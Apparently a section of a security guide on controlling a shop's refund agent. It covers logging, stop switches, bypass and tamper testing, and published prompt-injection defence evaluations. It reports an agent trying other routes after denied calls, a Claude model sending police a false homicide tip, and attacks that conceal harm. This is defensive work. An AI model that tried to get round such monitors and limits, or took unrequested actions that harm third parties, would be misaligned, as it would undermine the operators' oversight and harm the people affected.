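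An agent that makes a mistake shouldn't improvise the repair. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make a wrong decision worse by acting further on it. Ordinary software should instead run a compensating action prepared in advance, and check that this action hasn't already run, so that a retry doesn't charge a customer twice.

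Some actions cannot be undone, such as disclosing Bob's address or sending money to a stranger who then withdraws it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action, which would help employees save their attention for the irreversible ones.

### Logs and alerts

The shop can't cancel or compensate for an action it doesn't know about. The refund service should write a log entry before it pays and another when the provider answers, so that a crash in between leaves a first entry without a second. If the separate log service is unavailable, high-impact actions should stop.

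The AISVS draft calls for recording the delegated permissions and any approval, in addition to the details the refund service already records. Unlike an ordinary log, a signed approval lets an outsider verify which employee's passkey approved which refund. Kodathala and colleagues found no such record in any of the ten agent frameworks they reviewed.

A denied call deserves attention because it may be an early sign of an attack and the agent may try another route. After refusing several requests, an interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* saw the agent try a different approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

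But an alert for every denial would cause the same fatigue that makes approvals unreliable. Gusto, a payroll company that uses Claude Code, sees at least one classifier denial in about 10% of sessions. The shop should alert someone immediately when a session requests another customer's order, or when denials cluster, and put the rest in a daily summary. For more serious signals, the software can act before a person responds. Anthropic runs a classifier in its test environments that looks for attempts to escape, blocks the flagged call, ends the task and alerts a person.

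Alerts on denied actions also can't reveal harm from an action that was never forbidden. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, among other things, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

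The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so investigators didn't waste time on it. That was fortunate, because nobody at Anthropic could have warned them during those weeks. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

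For the refund agent, a similar delay would undo much of the benefit of the cap. If *C* is the daily cap and *T* the number of days before anyone notices, the possible loss is

*L* = *C* × *T*

From 18 July to 7 October is 81 days, and 81 × $2,000 = $162,000, close to the $200,000 the shop could have lost in one day with no cap. Comparing the provider's payments with the shop's returns and complaints every morning would reduce *T* to a day or two for most errors. An employee has to make that comparison using records the agent didn't write, because a false claim that passed every rule looks normal in the agent's log.

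### Who can stop the agent

Any employee who deals with customers should be able to stop refunds without asking permission, because a mistaken stop does little harm. Only the finance manager should be able to restart them, after comparing the provider's payments with the approved requests.

The switch should make the refund service reject every request, revoke the agent's tokens, and freeze queued refunds and replies. For systems with many agents, Level 3 of the AISVS draft requires a shutdown that finishes within a set time and prevents new agents from starting. Payments already sent to the provider may still go through, so someone has to check each one.

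A person will often be too slow to limit the first day's loss. At five refunds of $200 every ten minutes, a malfunctioning agent can reach the $2,000 cap in just over ten minutes. An employee who answers an alert after half an hour is too late to prevent any of that loss, so the circuit breaker has to act automatically. The employee's job is to keep the agent stopped until someone has found the cause, or it will lose another $2,000 when the cap resets. At least two people on every shift need access to the switch, including at weekends if the agent runs then.

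## Testing whether the enforcement can be bypassed

Any limit on the refund agent, from the $200 rule to the stop switch, may not work as intended in the running system. An owner or outside auditor can test these limits in a copy of the system connected to the payment provider's test mode, where refunds move no real money. The tests below follow the order of Anderson's three requirements, because analysing the refund check is of little use if payments can bypass it.

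### Replacing the model with a script

To test whether the check is always invoked, the tester replaces the language model with a short script that outputs whatever tool calls the tester chooses. The rest of the system is the same as in production.

A test with a real model may leave the check untested, because the model may refuse the forbidden request first. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), which presents a design for isolating customers of a shared tool server, avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker fully controls the agent's behaviour. If the protection holds under that assumption, it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Li and colleagues applied similar reasoning in thirteen experiments on coding agents, rating a boundary as degraded if it held only while the model complied.

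The test has five steps.

1. Take every forbidden effect from the inventory and add a few refunds that the rules permit.
2. Switch the check off and confirm that each forbidden request then works. Otherwise, a later refusal might only mean that the tester mistyped the request.
3. Switch the check on and have the script request each effect through every listed path. From the agent's own account, also contact the services directly, with credentials that are missing, forged or already used.
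4. Keep the system running through a full cycle of scheduled jobs, because the nightly refund script acts hours after the agent writes a note.
5. Compare the effects recorded by the payment provider, mail gateway and databases with the decisions in the check's log.

Giving every refund request a different amount, such as $31.07 and $31.08, makes each payment easy to trace. The system passes if every effect has its own earlier "allow" decision with the same values.

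| What the records contain | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| An effect with no decision | An unmediated path, or a fault in the log |
| An effect after a denial | The service ignored the check's answer |
| Two effects for one decision | A retry or a reused approval |
| An effect whose values differ from the decision | The check and the service read the request differently |
| An "allow" decision with no effect | A failed payment, or an effect that is still waiting |

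Disclosures are harder to match because a permitted outgoing message can contain private text. The tester can add an invented customer with a distinctive address to the order database, then search outgoing emails, network requests and outside logs for that address. The search can miss encoded text, so the tester should also check every outgoing destination against the approved list.

This test cannot detect harm that the rules allow, such as a refund for a lamp that arrived intact. *Kairos* distinguishes confinement (every effect passes through the monitor) from authorisation (the monitor releases the right effects). The script tests confinement thoroughly, but it tests authorisation only against the written rules. Testing how the system handles a false damage claim requires the real model.

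### Trying to change the rules from the agent's account

To test whether the enforcement is tamperproof, the tester works from the agent's account and tries to:

- edit the refund rules or switch the check from "block" to "warn"
- add an address to the network list
- read the payment key
- approve a pending refund
- delete or change a log entry
- alter the settings that deploy new versions.

Every attempt should fail, and the hashes of the rules and settings should be unchanged. The tester should also read the permission lists, because an attempt can fail for an unrelated reason, such as a wrong folder name.

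Testers should check separately whether the agent can change the enforcement rules indirectly. If another program deploys software from a folder the agent can write to, the agent can change the rules without permission to edit them. To test for this, testers should place a harmless marker in every location the agent can write to, run a normal release, and look for the markers in the deployed system.

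### Counting the trusted code and testing every rule

Third, the check must be small enough to analyse. The auditor lists every component whose failure could let a forbidden refund through. For the shop, these include the rules, the code that puts requests into canonical form, the login check, the code that builds the payment, and any libraries these use. A named reviewer should be able to read the shop's own part in full and explain it. If a 40-line policy depends on a 30,000-line library to parse amounts, the trusted code isn't small.

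Computers can test simple rules exhaustively. Suppose a customer bought a $600 table and has had no refund. The tester requests every refund amount from −$1.00 to $501.00, one cent at a time, and resets the records after each request. Of the 50,201 requests, the check should allow the 20,000 from $0.01 to $200, send the 30,000 from $200.01 to $500 to an employee, and deny the 201 that are zero, negative or above $500. A rule engine as fast as FORGE's would decide them all in about ten seconds. Someone who didn't write the code should work out the expected answers from the shop's written policy, or the test may repeat the programmer's misunderstanding.

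Rules that depend on earlier calls need to be tested on sequences of calls. Six kinds of call, such as a refund, a repeated refund and a cancellation, produce 1,554 sequences of one to four calls, which is few enough to test them all. Shivakumar and colleagues use software that searches a finite model of a workflow for ways to cause forbidden effects and ways to finish the task, and then replays what it finds on the tools. The search for ways to finish the task matters because a policy that refused every email would pass the search for forbidden effects, even if the task required sending one.

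A formal proof can cover more cases than any test, but it holds only under its assumptions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs about defences for agents and lists several assumptions that an auditor can turn into tests.

| Assumption | Test on the refund agent | What would break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete mediation: every tool call and every read of untrusted text passes through the monitor, which handles requests one by one | Send two refunds for one order at the same moment | A browser that the monitor doesn't control |
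| Mediated reads: untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | Put a marker in a delivery note and find when it first enters the prompt | Software that loads notes before asking the check |
| Fresh sessions: a new session keeps nothing from earlier untrusted text | Put a marker in one conversation and search the next one's prompt | Saved conversation summaries |
| Trusted channels: an attacker can't write to sources marked as trusted | Try to change each trusted field from a customer's account | A calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations |

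The refund agent fails the third test if it still saves summaries of its conversations. A proof that assumes each session starts fresh would then not apply to the agent, even if the proof is correct.

### Failing one layer at a time

The tests so far check whether each control works. The auditor also needs to know what happens when one fails, and the simplest way to find out is to disable it and measure the harm.

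| Layer assumed to have failed | How to simulate it | What should still hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Use the script | The refund rules and the mail restrictions |
| The policy check | Make it approve everything | The provider's limits of $500 a refund and $2,000 a day |
| The provider's limits | Remove them in test mode | The shop's own daily total of $1,000 |
| The employee | Approve every request immediately | The $500 maximum and both daily limits |
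| The reply tool's recipient rule | Let the script choose the address | The mail gateway's block on other customers' details |
| The agent's container | Run a hostile program inside it | The network list, and keys held elsewhere |

Even when the policy check approves everything, the provider should pay no more than ten $200 refunds a day, however many the script requests. The circuit breaker should also stop the refunds, so the tester should repeat the test with the breaker off to confirm that the cap works alone.

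Six layers also make 15 pairs. Most aren't worth testing, but the auditor should test any two layers that share a password, a rule file or an administrator, because one event could disable both. If the loss in such a test exceeds the agreed limit, the shop has to separate the two layers or accept a larger possible loss.

### Breaking the check on purpose

A check that works on a normal day may still allow payments when something near it fails. The tester causes each of these faults while the script requests an otherwise valid refund:

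- The decision point doesn't answer, or answers after the time limit.
- The request has a missing field, a repeated field or an amount that isn't a number.
- The policy file is missing, empty or unreadable.
- The order database is unavailable.
- The check's answer refers to a different request.

In every case, the shop should pay nothing, the agent should receive a refusal, and the log should record the reason. The refund used in each test should be valid, because the rules might refuse an invalid one anyway.

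The tester should test recovery from a fault separately. When the check restarts, requests that arrived during the fault should either expire or be checked against the current rules. The tester should also cut the connection just after the payment provider accepts a refund, and confirm that the shop doesn't pay the refund twice.

### When to repeat the tests

The shop doesn't always have to repeat every test when it changes the agent. If it changes only the model, the scripted test's results remain valid because that test didn't use a model, but the shop has to repeat the attacks on the real model and measure its usefulness again. A new tool requires a new inventory and another scripted test. A changed rule requires the exhaustive tests, including tests of requests that the rule should allow.

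Most of the scripted tests can run automatically before every release. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is meant for automated release testing, audits and purchasing, and an accompanying wiki suggests audit steps and evidence for each requirement. Test records should give the edition with each requirement number, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3".

Attacks on the model are harder to repeat. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) notes that most researchers don't release their attack software or models, for fear of misuse, so others can't rerun the attacks when a new model comes out. It also found attacks that succeeded against even the most robust models tested, so buying a better model doesn't remove the need for this testing.

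### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose testers send the agent 300 attack emails and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. More generally, the 95% upper bound *p* after *n* trials with no success satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. So 300 clean trials bound the rate at about 1% with 95% confidence, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single success in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

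The calculation requires independent trials. If the testers wrote 30 emails and reworded each one ten times, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. If no attack succeeds in 30 trials, the upper bound on the success rate is still about 10%. Even a true rate of 1% would give an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts a 63% chance of at least one success.

More importantly, the bound says little about an attacker who adapts, because it applies only to the kind of attack that the testers used.

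In the scripted test, sending 300 different requests is far more informative than sending one request 300 times, because ordinary code usually gives the same answer to the same request.

### Independent tests of Progent and CaMeL

Published tests of outside enforcement need the same careful reading. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues re-tested Progent on AgentDojo, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write Progent's policies. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, averaged over three runs. They then tried to fool the model that updates the policies by presenting the harmful action as harmless. This adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

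That second figure doesn't show that Progent resists adaptive attacks in general. The researchers tried one attack template on one weak model, and they suspect the template's gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. All three runs used the same eight user tasks from each of three groups, so their close agreement shows only that the measurement is repeatable on those tasks. One group, office work, had no successful attacks even without Progent. Without that group, the averages are about 39% with no defence, 6% with Progent and 4% under the adaptive attack.

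Progent also made the agent less useful. Under the standard attack, the share of user tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

Other tests from 2026 used stronger models, and one also used a more capable attacker. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write new versions of each planted text over six rounds. The model was told only how often earlier versions had worked. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a standard attack but gave the agent harder user tasks. *Kairos* also tested Progent and CaMeL for comparison with its own design. In the table, "tasks" means the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

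| Test and agent model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: Progent | Attacks: CaMeL | Tasks: no defence | Tasks: Progent | Tasks: CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Kairos*, standard attack, Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 5.4% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 82.1% | 40.4% |
| *AutoDojo*, adaptive attack, GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| *AutoDojo*, adaptive attack, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
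| *AgentDyn*, standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| *AgentDyn*, standard attack, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Both defences kept attack success low in these tests, including the adaptive ones, whereas adaptive attacks had defeated most model-level defences. This is the best evidence so far that enforcement outside the model is harder to defeat, but it has limits. The attacker in *AutoDojo* had no information about which defence it faced. Ma and colleagues also developed the attacks on Progent against a cheaper policy-writing model than the one in the final test, so they describe their results as a lower bound. None of these tests used the strongest models available in late 2026.

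An average success rate can also hide a weak spot. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Progent, adaptive attacks succeeded in 4.6% of all cases, but in 5 of the 24 cases (21%) where the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions an outside text contained. Such tasks are rare in AgentDojo but may be common in office work.

The *AgentDyn* rows show how much usefulness a defence can lose when the right steps aren't known in advance. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, but all 60 *AgentDyn* tasks do. The *AgentDyn* tasks also contain helpful instructions from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Progent had to set permissions for more than 30 tools on average, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful one. CaMeL, which writes its program before reading anything, completed no tasks. Its 0.0% attack success rate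 is not evidence of good security, because an agent that did nothing would score the same. *AgentDyn* also acknowledges that its attacks were fairly weak, so it is better evidence about usefulness than about security.

Outside enforcement doesn't always reduce task completion this much. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content. On the *AgentDyn* tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 59.1% to 2.9%, while task completion fell only from 46.7% to 43.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell more, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Several of the researchers behind *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, so this result needs an independent test.

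A later test, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), appears to contradict the others. It adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that do everything through a shell, and ran each adaptation on 200 cases with each of five models. Neither measurably reduced attack success. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1% under the Progent adaptation.

The result suggests that a defence built for named tools may not work when the agent's only tool is a shell. But Nguyen and colleagues tested adaptations, and they don't extend their conclusion to the original systems. Their measure also makes outside enforcement hard to assess. A language model read each run and counted it as compromised if the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, so a run could still count as a successful attack if the agent tried to obey and the check blocked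 the command. To find out whether money moved, an owner has to look at the payment provider's records.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

The shop still needs its own adaptive test, aimed at what its rules permit. Narisetty and colleagues say the next attacks to try are those that use only authorised actions. Testers should be given the refund rules, a fixed number of customer accounts and several weeks to work. They could, for example, try to get a refund for an undamaged item or get a misleading sentence into a reply.

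Testers should report how much money was lost and how many attempts it took, because a success rate alone doesn't show whether each successful attack cost $5 or $200. They also shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what it did. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) treats concealment as part of the attacker's aim, so the user's request may appear to finish normally while the harm happens.

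### Acceptance checklist for the refund agent

The owner should set the numbers below before testing starts, or there will be pressure to adjust them to fit the results. The usefulness threshold is an example.

| Test | Pass condition | Finding that blocks release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted model, every listed path | Each effect matches one earlier "allow" decision with the same values | Any effect without a matching decision |
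| Invented customer's details | They appear only in that customer's own replies and approved internal records | Any copy sent elsewhere |
| Changes from the agent's account | Rules, settings and existing log entries stay the same | Any successful change, or a readable payment key |
| Trusted code | A named person has reviewed all the shop's own code and listed the rest | A component or credential missing from the list |
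| Exhaustive refund rules | All 50,201 answers match the written policy | Any wrong "allow", or an unexplained refusal |
| Policy check approves everything | Losses stay within $500 a refund and $2,000 a day | A payment above either limit |
| Faults and restarts | No payment while the check is unavailable, and no unchecked backlog afterwards | Any payment without a valid decision |
| Duplicate and simultaneous requests | One payment for each approved refund | A second payment |
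| Employee approval | Changed, reused and expired approvals all fail | A payment that differs from what the employee approved |
| Stop switch | No new refund leaves after an employee uses it | The agent can restart refunds, or another path still pays |
| Adaptive attacks on the real model | Losses stay within the limit the owner accepted in writing | A larger loss, or any disclosure of another customer's data |
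| Usefulness | The agent handles at least 90% of 200 ordinary emails correctly | A lower score, or employees bypassing the check to get work done |
| Version record | The tested model, tools, rules and settings are the ones going live | Any difference without a repeat of the affected tests |
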